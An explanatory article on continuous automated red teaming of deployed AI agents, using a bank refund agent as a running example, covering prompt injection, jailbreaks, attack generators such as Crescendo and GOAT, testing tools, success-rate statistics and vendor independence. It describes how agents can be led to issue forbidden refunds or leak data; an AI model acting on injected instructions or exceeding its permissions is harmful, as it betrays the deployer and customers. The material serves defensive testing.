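# Continuous automated adversarial testing of deployed AI systems, and the independence of vendor safety benchmarks

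## Red teaming, attack success rates and the parties involved

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures before others do. The practice comes from computer security. Companies that deploy chatbots and AI agents (programs in which a language model uses software tools as well as writing text) now do much of their red teaming with automated testing tools, also called scanners. These programs generate attacks on an AI system, record and judge the responses, and can repeat the test whenever the system changes. Many of the firms that sell scanners, or the models being tested, also publish safety scores and rankings. These scores are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and the firms running the tests often have a commercial interest in the results.

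### A bank's customer-service agent

A bank might use an agent to answer its customer chat. A language model from an outside supplier writes the replies. The bank adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), a store of policy documents for the agent to search, and tools for looking up accounts, changing contact details and issuing refunds. The target system is the model together with everything the bank has added. In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) built a simulated bank with roughly this setup, including 17 tools and 698 internal policy documents. They worry that a caller who hasn't verified their identity can get at all of it just by talking.

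A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a persuasive story that gets a bank customer a refund the bank's policy forbids. The textbook jailbreak asks for something plainly harmful, such as malware, which gives a well-trained model good reason to be suspicious. An improper refund request is harder to recognize. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a red-teaming platform for agents, covers six categories of risk in customer service. In five of them, no agent carried out a malicious request that the attacker made openly. The exception was financial fraud, probably because the same refund command is used for genuine and false complaints, and an agent can tell them apart only by the company's own thresholds.

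Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads. A merchant in a payment dispute, for example, might send the bank an invoice containing hidden instructions, which the agent then follows against the wishes of the bank and its customer. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling a recruiter's screening system to approve it. He thinks the flaw may never go away entirely. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a run of text that has no such separation.

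Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls instructions hidden in content "indirect" prompt injection and those typed by the user "direct". *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025), a benchmark of customers who manipulate service agents over refunds and billing, covers only the direct kind. For testing, it is more useful to reserve the term for hidden instructions, because this separates a dishonest customer from a stranger who may never open the chat.

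The bank can add guardrails against both attacks, meaning filters or monitors around the model that block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. One might be a second, smaller model that screens each message. Another might be an ordinary rule in the payment software that requires a human signature for any refund above a certain amount.

### Testing the model or testing the application

A tester can attack the bare model or the whole application, and the two tests measure different things. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is close to a bare-model test. Its basic unit is one prompt and one response, with no memory of earlier exchanges, and it excludes attacks that develop over several turns or exploit the surrounding infrastructure. This is a sensible way to compare suppliers, but a bank can't use the results to determine whether its agent will pay out on a false dispute, because the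 test doesn't include the bank's refund policy or payment tools.

The set-up around a model can make the system more or less resistant to attack. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), 2,200 attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time against an undefended agent, and 3.7% of the time after the developers added a guard model and put safety rules in the prompt. Pai and Xian ran Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash as their bank agent. It withstood 64.5% of attacks when they gave it the relevant policy documents, but 51.0% when it had to find the documents itself. These were preliminary single runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a plausible cause is that the agent sometimes failed to find the rule it needed to apply.

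Testers also have to decide whether to count the violations a model attempts or only those that take effect. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that under one set of conditions Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases, while violations took effect in 41%. Controls outside the model stopped the rest. A bank that counts only refunds paid would see the lower number, and would not learn about the blocked attempts until someone loosened a permission check and they began to succeed.

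*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's report on a pilot backed by the Singapore government, argues for testing applications because a real application has to meet the expectations of a particular industry and organisation, and has more parts that can fail than a model alone. *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, therefore advises testers to send attacks through the system's own interface, so that the attacks meet the production filters. It also advises them to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system.

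### The attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate. A tester writes down 200 attack goals for the bank's agent, such as obtaining a refund for a purchase that never took place or reading another customer's address. The testing tool attacks, and a judge (a rule, a model or a person) decides for each goal whether the attack achieved it. If 40 of the 200 succeed, then

attack success rate = goals achieved ÷ goals attempted = 40 ÷ 200 = 20%.

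Some benchmarks report the percentage of attacks withstood instead of the attack success rate. When Pai and Xian compared four agents with the documents supplied, the agents withstood between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 attacks, so the attack success rates were between 35.5% and 50.5%.

The 20% attack success rate is the share of attacks on the tester's list that succeeded, and a different list would give a different rate. It does not measure the chance that a given customer will steal the bank's money. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) uses the example of a banking chatbot to argue that the rate may mislead unless the attacks concern banking, and that comparing two applications by their rates alone can be seriously misleading.

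This is also the score in its simplest form. In practice, judges make mistakes, and ten tries at one goal may count as one attempt or as ten. Even the short definitions in the literature use different denominators. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, refers to the proportion of tests that the system failed, whereas Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, counts attempts, so one harmful request disguised in several ways is counted several times.

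### Why one test before launch is not enough

A bank that tests its AI agent in March may be running a different system by June if the supplier has retired the old model, the compliance team has rewritten the refund policy, or a developer has connected a new tool. Each of these changes can introduce a vulnerability or remove one.

A newer model may be less safe than the one before. Franco, who heads an AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. Across the two attack methods he used on all three, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Most of the difference came from simple persuasion, a single rewording with no follow-up, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. He had switched to a newer attacker model between the two rounds, so part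 of the rise may reflect a better attacker. Even so, a deployer who upgraded without retesting would have had no basis for assuming that the old result still held.

NIST points out that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that its results may no longer hold once somebody invents a new attack, even if the bank has changed nothing.

The same system can also give different answers to the same input. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts switched at least once between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. At temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% still switched. Larsen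 attributes this partly to tiny numerical differences in the hardware and partly to an inconsistent judge. The percentages may not apply to other systems, because these models are far smaller than the ones a bank would probably buy and requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable type of prompt. But *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites studies from medicine, education and software engineering in which answers also varied under constant settings.

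One refusal is therefore weak evidence for the bank, because an attack that failed on Monday may work on Tuesday even if nothing has changed. OWASP advises testers to run each test several times, report how often an attack reproduces rather than a single pass or fail, and rerun the tests regularly after launch.

### Who tests, and who pays

The model developer is the company that trains and supplies the model. It wants to find dangerous faults before its customers do, and it also wants its model to compare well with competitors' models. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that builds the model into a product or internal system and is responsible for its use. It needs a list of failures it can fix and evidence to show a regulator. It also needs the agent to keep serving honest customers, because an agent that refused every refund would pass most attack tests but be of no use to them.

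A testing vendor sells testing tools or services, often together with guardrails. It wants to find real failures and to keep customers paying for testing. An outside evaluator tests systems it neither builds nor sells, and usually wants others to trust and use its findings. How independent it is depends on its funding, its access to the system and its freedom to publish.

Most of the money comes from the deployer. The bank pays the developer to use the model and the vendor to test it. Developers also hire vendors. Outside evaluators generally rely on public money, grants, membership fees or support from the industry they examine.

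Real cases don't always fit these definitions neatly. The Singapore pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, on the condition that the tester had neither built nor deployed the application. AI Verify Foundation lists two banks among the deployers, Standard Chartered and UOB, and the consultancy PwC was the tester for both. PwC describes itself as the independent tester of the Standard Chartered tool, which drafts emails to wealth-management clients. PwC was an outside evaluator in this pilot, but its business resembles a testing vendor's because it sells assurance work to companies like banks.

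Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, describes a more ordinary arrangement, in which it built an agent for internal use and the testing vendor DeepKeep attacked it. Benchmarks that look academic can also have commercial ties. Pai and Xian work at LeanMCP, a company whose software carried the model traffic in their experiments, and a Google Cloud grant paid for computing. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first among the four agents. Nothing in the paper suggests that the grant affected the scores, but a reader comparing suppliers would want to know about it.

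### From manual red teaming to testing tools

In early red teaming of language models, people mostly typed prompts by hand to try to make the model misbehave. CSET compares red teaming to a bank hiring a team to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about a confidence trickster gives them personnel files. A team with the wrong equipment may leave the bank with a false sense of security. The choice of equipment affects coverage, the share of a system's relevant weaknesses that a test could find, in a way that more attempts alone do not.

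Skilled people are slow and expensive, however, and as Srivastava and colleagues note, they cannot repeat a large test every time something changes. Software can. By late 2024 there were enough open-source testing tools for Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, to compare four of the most widely used:

- garak, associated with the chip maker Nvidia
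- PyRIT, from Microsoft
- Giskard, from a company of the same name
- CyberSecEval, from Meta, which concentrates on insecure and malicious code

All four tools pair a component that attacks the target with one that judges the results, but their attacks differed considerably. garak relied mainly on static attacks, which are fixed in advance, while PyRIT could also run adaptive ones, which change in response to what the target does. Their makers include Meta, which trains models, Microsoft, which sells access to them, and Nvidia, which sells the chips they run on. The industry under test was therefore supplying much of the free testing software from early on.

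CSET later examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. Some, like garak, include ready-made attacks. Others, like Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, provide a testing framework for which testers supply their own attacks. This suits an unusual system such as the bank's but requires people who can write code. Promptfoo, another open-source tool, is designed for ordinary software teams. According to the software-comparison site Toolradar, it offers more than 50 plug-ins for different weaknesses and can run each time a programmer proposes a change.

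By April 2026, the commercial market for these tools was large enough for OWASP to publish its *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026). The products range from consulting engagements to automated platforms. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* is largely meant to help them tell the difference. The security company Palo Alto Networks has bought the testing vendor Protect AI, and in March 2026 the model developer OpenAI bought Promptfoo, whose core remains open source.

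## How testing tools generate attacks

Most of these products work in the same basic way. The tester must first tell the tool what the application is for, choose which harms to look for, and connect the tool to the system. According to *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from the security company NVISO, an attacking model then usually writes a prompt to suit the application, the tool sends it and captures the reply, and a grading model marks the reply as a pass or a fail.

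### One refund test, step by step

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its agent will refund a purchase that never took place.

The tester starts by describing the agent in a sentence or two. Giskard's *How the Scan Works* recommends stating whom the agent serves, what it may do and what it must refuse. For the retail bank's support agent, the description should mention that a refund needs a matching transaction. A tester who writes only "a chatbot" will get generic attacks and a shallow report. If the tester leaves out the agent's purpose, Promptfoo infers it from the application's prompts, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. This could miss a refund rule that the bank keeps in its policy documents.

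Next the tester chooses harm categories. Promptfoo's list ranges from hate speech to unauthorized data access, and it also has finance tests, such as whether the agent invents market data. A custom policy is probably the best fit for the refund. The tester writes down the bank's rule, and the tool generates attempts to break it. Promptfoo generates five tests per category by default.

The attack generator turns the rule into something a customer might say. In this test, a caller describes a plausible purchase and complains when the agent can't find it.

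The tool then needs a connection to the target. Promptfoo's *Architecture* lists several, including a web interface, an automated browser and a direct connection to the model. The direct connection would bypass the bank's filters and refund tools. Giskard sends only the newest message at each turn, so the tester must make sure the bank's system keeps track of the conversation. If the tester declares that the agent handles only single messages, Giskard drops the attacks that need a conversation, including the one in which the caller complains.

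The tool records each exchange, and a judge decides whether the agent broke the rule. Giskard uses a language model as the judge because text matching can't determine whether a paragraph amounts to financial advice. Promptfoo lets the deployer add guidance that overrides its normal grading criteria. Under one sample, an agent passes if it discusses investment funds by name and fails only if it gives specific advice. A bank could use such guidance to fit the test to its policy, or to count real failures as passes. Judges also wrongly pass some responses and wrongly fail others, so Giskard advises testers to read a failed conversation before they report a bug.

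The last step is the report. In Giskard's illustration, one category shows no failures in 20 tests, while another shows no failures because no tests ran. A manager who looked only at the column of failures would mistake the untested category for one that passed. A category can go untested when the tester caps the total number of tests, because Giskard divides that total among its generators at random and some may get none.

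### Four kinds of generator

The simplest generator is a fixed library of prompts, which replays the same attacks against every target. It needs no model to write the attacks, and it makes two systems easy to compare. But as Giskard points out, passing such a test shows that an agent can handle a known public collection, not that it follows the deployer's own rules. Libraries can also have few prompts in languages other than English. Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities* explains that its library-based generators skip any language their collections don't include.

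Tools expand these libraries by translating, paraphrasing or encoding the prompts. They can also append a string of apparent nonsense, which an optimizer has found makes an open model more compliant. Giskard's *Generators* warns that its strings suit English and may not work on translated prompts.

In the second approach, a model writes the attacks from the description of the application. Giskard's broadest generator has a model write rules that the agent should follow, by default five in each of eight categories, and then write a realistic request meant to make the agent break each rule. This requires extra model calls, and two scans of the same agent produce different tests unless the tester saves the first set. The generator is also likely to miss any rule the description leaves out.

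The attacking model may also refuse to take part. The *Red teaming quickstart* for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, warns that the default model can decline to play the attacker and that these refusals appear in the results as errors. A tester who counted these errors as failed attacks would make the target look safer than it is.

A third kind of generator uses an attacking model to steer a whole conversation. In Crescendo, the attacker opens with harmless questions and gradually moves towards its goal, which works against agents that check each message separately but not the conversation as a whole. In GOAT, the attacker switches tactics when one fails. Giskard allows each method up to ten turns, so a single test may need ten replies from the target, plus calls to the attacker and the judge.

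These attackers can vary their tactics, but their goals may be fixed. Giskard's Crescendo generator comes with eight objectives, including botulinum toxin, sabotage and a moon-landing hoax. An attacker could pursue all eight skilfully and the bank would still learn very little about how its system handles refunds.

The number of attacks also depends on how many methods the tool tries against each goal. With ten methods and 28 goals, trying every method on every goal takes 280 attacks. Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* describes a procedure in PyRIT that needs fewer. The software tries unused methods first. After that it usually picks the method with the best record so far, but one time in five it picks at random in case another method works better. It stops working on a goal after one success or three failures, so 28 goals need at most 84 attacks. The disadvantage is that a developer who blocks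 the successful method won't know whether the untried ones would have worked too.

Microsoft's documentation includes an example run, from before version 1.0, in which six of seven goals succeeded within two tries. The summary shows a success rate of only 46% because it also counts the failed tries and the unmodified prompts that the tool sent for comparison.

The fourth kind is an agent that plans a whole campaign and uses what it learns along the way. Promptfoo (2025) describes a system that keeps a memory across the phases of a test. In one example, it planned to query a prescription system with a patient's ID number it had already obtained. At the bank, an attacker could similarly use an account number revealed in one conversation to pass a check in the next. No fixed library could contain this attack, because the number exists only in that bank's system. But a planning agent can misunderstand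 its instructions or choose a poor method, and its campaigns are probably harder to repeat exactly.

Buyers can't reliably tell from a product's name which kind they are getting. Microsoft (2025) calls one of its products the AI Red Teaming Agent, but Microsoft's *Scenarios* describes the PyRIT component built for it as a preconfigured scenario, in which the tester picks attacks from a list or chooses a difficulty level.

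### How garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Promptfoo differ

garak and Giskard start from opposite ends. garak starts from known weaknesses. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the page for version 0.18.0, counts more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts aimed at a particular failure. As garak explains in its reference guide, each probe also names the detectors that should check the replies. By default the tool runs every active probe and collects five responses to each prompt. Besides static attacks, it now has adaptive ones, including a version of GOAT, and a module for attacking agents. The bank could run all this with little preparation, though most of it would have nothing to do with banking.

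Giskard, now at version 3.0.1, starts from the application being tested. Its scan combines model-written attacks, steered conversations and fixed libraries into a suite that the tester can inspect, edit and save as a file. The free version has seven attack generators. The company's paid platform offers more than 50 probes, so the free scan is partly an introduction to a larger product.

PyRIT gives the tester more control but requires more work. Microsoft designed its prompts, attack methods, converters (which translate or disguise a prompt), targets and scorers to be interchangeable. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, describes PyRIT as "the building blocks, not the pipeline". That slightly understates the current version, since Microsoft's *PyRIT* page for version 1.2.1 lists a command-line scanner and a graphical interface alongside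 the programming framework. Most of the ready-made campaigns also send each harmful request without any disguise, so the tester can see how much the attack method adds.

Promptfoo needs less assembly. The tester fills in a configuration file that lists the harms to test for separately from the ways to deliver the attacks. A plugin generates requests for one kind of harm, such as exposing personal data, and a strategy then disguises each request or turns it into a longer conversation. The software on the tester's computer gets its attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service and refines them until one works or it reaches a limit. A bank would want to know what information about its system this process sends outside the bank. Giskard raises the same question, because it sends the agent's replies, including any customer records they contain, to the model provider the tester has chosen.

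Although the four tools are designed differently, they share some attacks and test data. Garak, Giskard and Promptfoo all include GOAT, while Giskard and PyRIT both include Crescendo. Giskard, PyRIT and Promptfoo can all use HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and PyRIT has a campaign that imitates one of garak's probes. A bank that passes scans from two of these tools may therefore have passed some of the same tests twice.

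### Dreadnode's red-teaming agent

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent that runs a red-teaming campaign from plain-language instructions. All three work at Dreadnode, a testing vendor. The agent requires access to Dreadnode's platform, and users pay for computing and storage. The underlying software library is open source.

The operator types in a goal. The agent chooses among more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers, writes a program that combines them, runs it and reports the results. If the target resists single messages, the operator can ask for longer conversations without setting everything up again. Many of the attack methods, including Crescendo, were already well known. The agent takes over the work of choosing and combining them, which the paper argues can take a specialist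 weeks.

For their case study, the researchers attacked Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. They tested the bare model on 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. The agent used three attack methods and four transformations, and ran some attacks with no transformation. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and no human wrote any code. Another model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the results.

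The paper's headline attack success rate is about 85%, but its table of outcomes lists 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. The paper gives no formula for the 85%, but the platform recorded 573 "findings" across 674 attacks, which is also 85%. Only 421 attacks ended in full or partial compliance, so the other 152 findings seem to have come from attacks that the target refused. The table also lists exactly 152 low-severity findings. If this reading is right, 85% is the share of attacks that scored above a low threshold, and about 60% is a fairer estimate of how often the model did what the attacker wanted.

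The rates for the three methods are puzzling too, because all are at least 96% and so can't average out to 85%. Crescendo and Graph of Attacks with Pruning both scored 100%, and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a model tries several lines of attack and drops the weak ones, scored 96%. These rates must have been counted differently, perhaps by goal.

The speed is impressive, and the study shows that someone who can't program could run a large test in an afternoon, but it is weaker evidence that the agent plans well. The success rate was 80% even when the prompts weren't transformed, which suggests an easy target. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't formally compared the agent's choices with those of human experts, and they didn't time a human team on the same job. A comparison with a simple script running the same three methods would have helped separate the value of the agent's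 planning from that of the attacks. Dreadnode's catalogue includes attacks on agents that use tools, but this case study didn't test any.

### When the target can act

When an agent can issue refunds, the attacker wants a payment, and the agent's chat reply is only indirect evidence that it made one. For example, Promptfoo's sample grading instructions mark "I've booked your flight to Paris" as a failure because the agent took an unauthorized action. But a language model can write that sentence without booking anything, or refuse politely after the booking has gone through.

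The tester can avoid both errors by checking the state of the system. For the refund test, the bank sets up a copy of its systems and creates a fictitious customer who has made no purchases, so any refund to that customer is wrong. After the attack, an ordinary rule checks the payment records. If they show a refund, the attack succeeded, regardless of what the agent wrote. The log of tool calls also shows any refund that the agent requested but a separate control blocked. The bank then restores the copy's original records so that one test doesn't affect the next.

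To detect a forbidden transfer of data, the tester can plant a canary, a made-up piece of information that should never leave its place, such as the address of another fictitious customer. If the address turns up in a reply, an outgoing email or a web request, the agent has leaked it. Promptfoo's tests for coding agents check whether the agent reads canaries outside its workspace, changes files it shouldn't touch or makes unauthorized network requests. For agents in general, Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* recommends testing whether an attacker can trick the agent into reaching data or functions outside its permitted scope.

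General-purpose tools may need extra work before they can do this. Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* explains that a check can be either a plain assertion about the recorded interaction or a model's judgement. But the basic connection in Giskard's guide passes on only the customer's question and the agent's answer, so the bank's developers would have to add the tool calls and payment records themselves.

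Prompt injection also complicates the connection. Giskard's tests put the hidden instruction in the customer's message, for instance in a pasted bank statement. A dishonest merchant's invoice would reach the agent by another route, so the tester has to put the document where the agent will find it. PyRIT allows this by treating a file store as a separate target. The tool could place the invoice in the store and open an ordinary conversation about the dispute, and the bank could then check whether any money or data had moved.

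State checks find only the changes that someone thought to look for. If the tester checks only the payment records and the attacker changes a customer's phone number, the test will pass. Some harms, such as bad investment advice, change none of the bank's records, so the bank still needs a judge that can read the conversation.

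## Running the tests continuously on a deployed system

"Continuous" testing usually means frequent testing. The tool runs when the system changes, on a schedule, or before a release, and each run normally includes attacks that worked in the past.

### What starts a test

Any change that could alter the agent's answers is a reason to test again. Langfuse, whose software tracks how language-model applications behave, lists edits to the prompt, new or upgraded models, changes to document retrieval and changes to tools, including a reworded description of what a tool does. A change in settings is also a reason to retest. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested attacks on 15 commercial models. Multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 45 percentage points less often with reasoning mode on than with it off. A bank that switched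 such a mode off to save money could make its agent more vulnerable without changing its own code.

The bank won't see every change, because a supplier can update a model without telling its customers. Scheduled runs are meant to catch these unannounced updates. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* suggests replaying the existing attacks every day and generating new ones weekly or monthly.

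A release gate blocks a new version if its test results are too poor. Promptfoo's sample gate stops a release when the attack success rate exceeds 15%. A bank's system could go from its usual rate of 3% to 12% and still pass, so the gate should also compare the new version with the old one. Conley and Chang suggest acting on a rise of 3 percentage points in the weakest areas. They based that margin on the statistical uncertainty in their own tests, which used 2,006 single-message prompts per model. A bank that runs 200 would need a wider margin.

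Percentages are a poor guide to the worst failures. If the agent pays a refund to a fictitious customer, the bank should probably hold the release whether this happened once in 50 attacks or once in 5,000. OWASP warns against dismissing high-impact results just because they are rare. It also recommends testing ordinary requests to make sure honest customers still get served.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant still in development. Every code change triggered tests of task success, memory of the conversation, response time, safety and citation of sources. A version that met all five thresholds went ahead, and one that narrowly missed waited for an engineer's decision. The gate rejected a version outright if any score fell below 70% of its threshold. The safety threshold was 95%, so a safety score led to outright rejection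 only if it was below 66.5%. A version that failed a quarter of its safety tests would have waited for an engineer's decision.

Testing each change as it is made should also make faults cheaper to fix. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming inside companies, found that some organisations treated it as "the last pass", when development was usually complete and any finding could mean expensive rework.

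### Known attacks and new ones

Regression testing checks whether known attacks still fail, while discovery looks for attacks that nobody has yet tried on the system. A good programme turns discoveries into regression tests. Giskard's *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test* demonstrates this on a deliberately weak support bot by scanning it, saving the attacks, strengthening the bot, replaying the same attacks and keeping one as a permanent check. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends the same two stages and suggests using the records as evidence in a product's safety case.

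Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* automates the replay by adding past failures to the next scan of the same target. The tool identifies the target by its label, so a team that renames its chatbot would presumably lose the history. Adding old failures also changes the mix of attacks, so the overall success rate is hard to compare with the previous scan's.

The pass rate on known attacks can rise while the system barely improves against new ones. Suppose that in January 40 of the bank's 200 attacks succeed. The developers tune the guardrail against those 40, and by June only four of the original 200 still work, so the pass rate has risen from 80% to 98%. But the tool also generates 200 new attacks in each of those months, of which 40 succeed in January and 38 in June. The guardrail now recognizes the old attacks, perhaps by little more than their wording, but the agent is almost as easy to fool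 with new ones as it was in January.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a gap of this kind in publicly available guardrails. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects that the guardrail's training data included the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, since more than half presented harmful requests as business or research work. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points on the same prompts.

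In Maiorano's results, which cover 38 runs and more than 20 releases, the safety score changed only when the set of questions changed. It was 97.0% in all nine runs with the 59-question set and in all nine with the 86-question set. The score doesn't show whether the releases had no effect on safety or the questions couldn't detect one.

Teams can also mistake a newly discovered weakness for a regression. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* sensibly advises security teams to keep adding new attack techniques to their scans. But it also treats an agent as having regressed if it passed every test at launch, then failed new ones after a model update. The old version might have failed the new tests too. A team can check by running the new attacks against both versions, if the supplier still offers the old model.

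Withholding some attacks from the developers who tune the guardrail also helps, as does reporting the results on known and new attacks separately. The search for new attacks has no natural end. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to find new attacks on its browser agent so that it can patch them. Like David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, as Fortune (2025) reported.

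### How many attacks a run needs

Suppose the bank runs 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, a clean run would happen with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A clean result would therefore be unlikely if the rate were much above 1%, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of attacks. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a fraudster may use a different kind.

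Rarer failures take far more attacks to rule out. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 attacks with no failures, and ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes 29,956. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, argues that a clean result is good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

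Small tests give the least precise results for individual categories. The sample configuration in Promptfoo's drift guide generates ten tests per category, before the tool disguises them. If all ten attacks in a category fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate for that category is still 26%.

Comparing two versions takes more attacks than a clean run at a similar rate. Suppose the bank wants to notice if its attack success rate doubles from 2% to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of catching a real rise. The standard formula for the number of attacks in each run is

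n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, the answer is roughly 1,140.

| What the bank wants to establish | Independent attacks needed |
|---|---|
| Rate below 1%, after a clean run | 299 |
| Rate below 0.1%, after a clean run | 2,995 |
| Rate below 0.01%, after a clean run | 29,956 |
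| Rise from 2% to 4% | about 1,140 per run |
| Fall from 1% to 0.5% | about 4,670 per run |

In Maiorano's study, each extra test added about six seconds. At that pace, 1,140 tests run one after another would take just under two hours, and ten-turn conversations would take much longer. Replaying the same attacks on both versions can reduce the number of tests needed, because the tester then looks only at attacks whose result changed, and differences in difficulty between attacks largely cancel out.

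### Why repeated attempts aren't independent

Trying 30 attacks ten times each would give the bank less information than trying 300 different attacks. If an attack fails on the first try, the next nine tries are likely to fail too, because they use the same wording and target the same weakness. In the extreme case, where each attack either always works or never does, the 300 attempts contain only 30 independent results. If none succeeded, the upper bound would then be 9.5% instead of 1%.

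Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tries per attack and ρ measures how closely the results of those tries go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). With ten tries and a ρ of only 0.1, the bank's 300 attempts are worth about 158. With a ρ of 0.5 they are worth about 55. The correction is approximate, but it also applies to paraphrases of one attack, which is how many tools fill out their tests.

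The same mistake can exaggerate the danger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent tries. But a 1% average across different attacks doesn't necessarily mean that a persistent attacker will achieve 60% of all goals. If one attack in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average is also 1%, but only one will have succeeded after 90 tries at each. Real systems probably fall somewhere between these cases, so a bank can't work out what a patient fraudster would achieve from the average success rate of a single try.

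Repeating an attack shows how reliably it works. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) tried each of 384 different attacks 50 times. The 384 attacks were enough to estimate the overall success rate to within 5 percentage points, and the 50 repeats measured each attack's own success rate.

Repeating an attack is also the right way to check a repair. If the attack used to work one time in five, a single replay would fail 80% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. The bank would need 14 failed replays in a row to bring the chance of missing an unrepaired fault below 5%.

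Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on earlier replies. To get a second trial, the tester must start again with nothing carried over.

A few campaigns can still be good evidence if they break unsafe systems much more often than safe ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against the bank's agent, the odds that the agent is safe rise ninefold. If the campaign broke 90% of both kinds, its failure would not change those odds. The bank could estimate how well its campaign finds faults by removing the refund rule from a copy of the agent and attacking the copy.

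### False alarms

A nightly gate with a 5% false-alarm rate will probably raise at least one false alarm within a month. Over 30 independent nights in which nothing has changed, the chance is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Separate gates for each category make this worse. With 20 categories, each with its own 5% gate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% each night if the categories are independent. The results from different nights aren't fully independent if the bank compares them all with the same original run. If that run had an unusually low success rate, false alarms may occur night after night.

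*Responsible AI Model Evaluations* (Naik, 2026) shows how much results can vary between runs. Naik tested models nine times over six weeks, drawing 400 attacks for each run. The success rate against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 4.00% to 7.50%, a spread of 3.5 points. Chance alone would typically produce about that spread over nine such runs if the true rate never changed. Between April 17 and April 24, the rate also rose by roughly three points for four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. A second sample of prompts that was harder to resist is a more likely explanation than both companies weakening their models in the same week.

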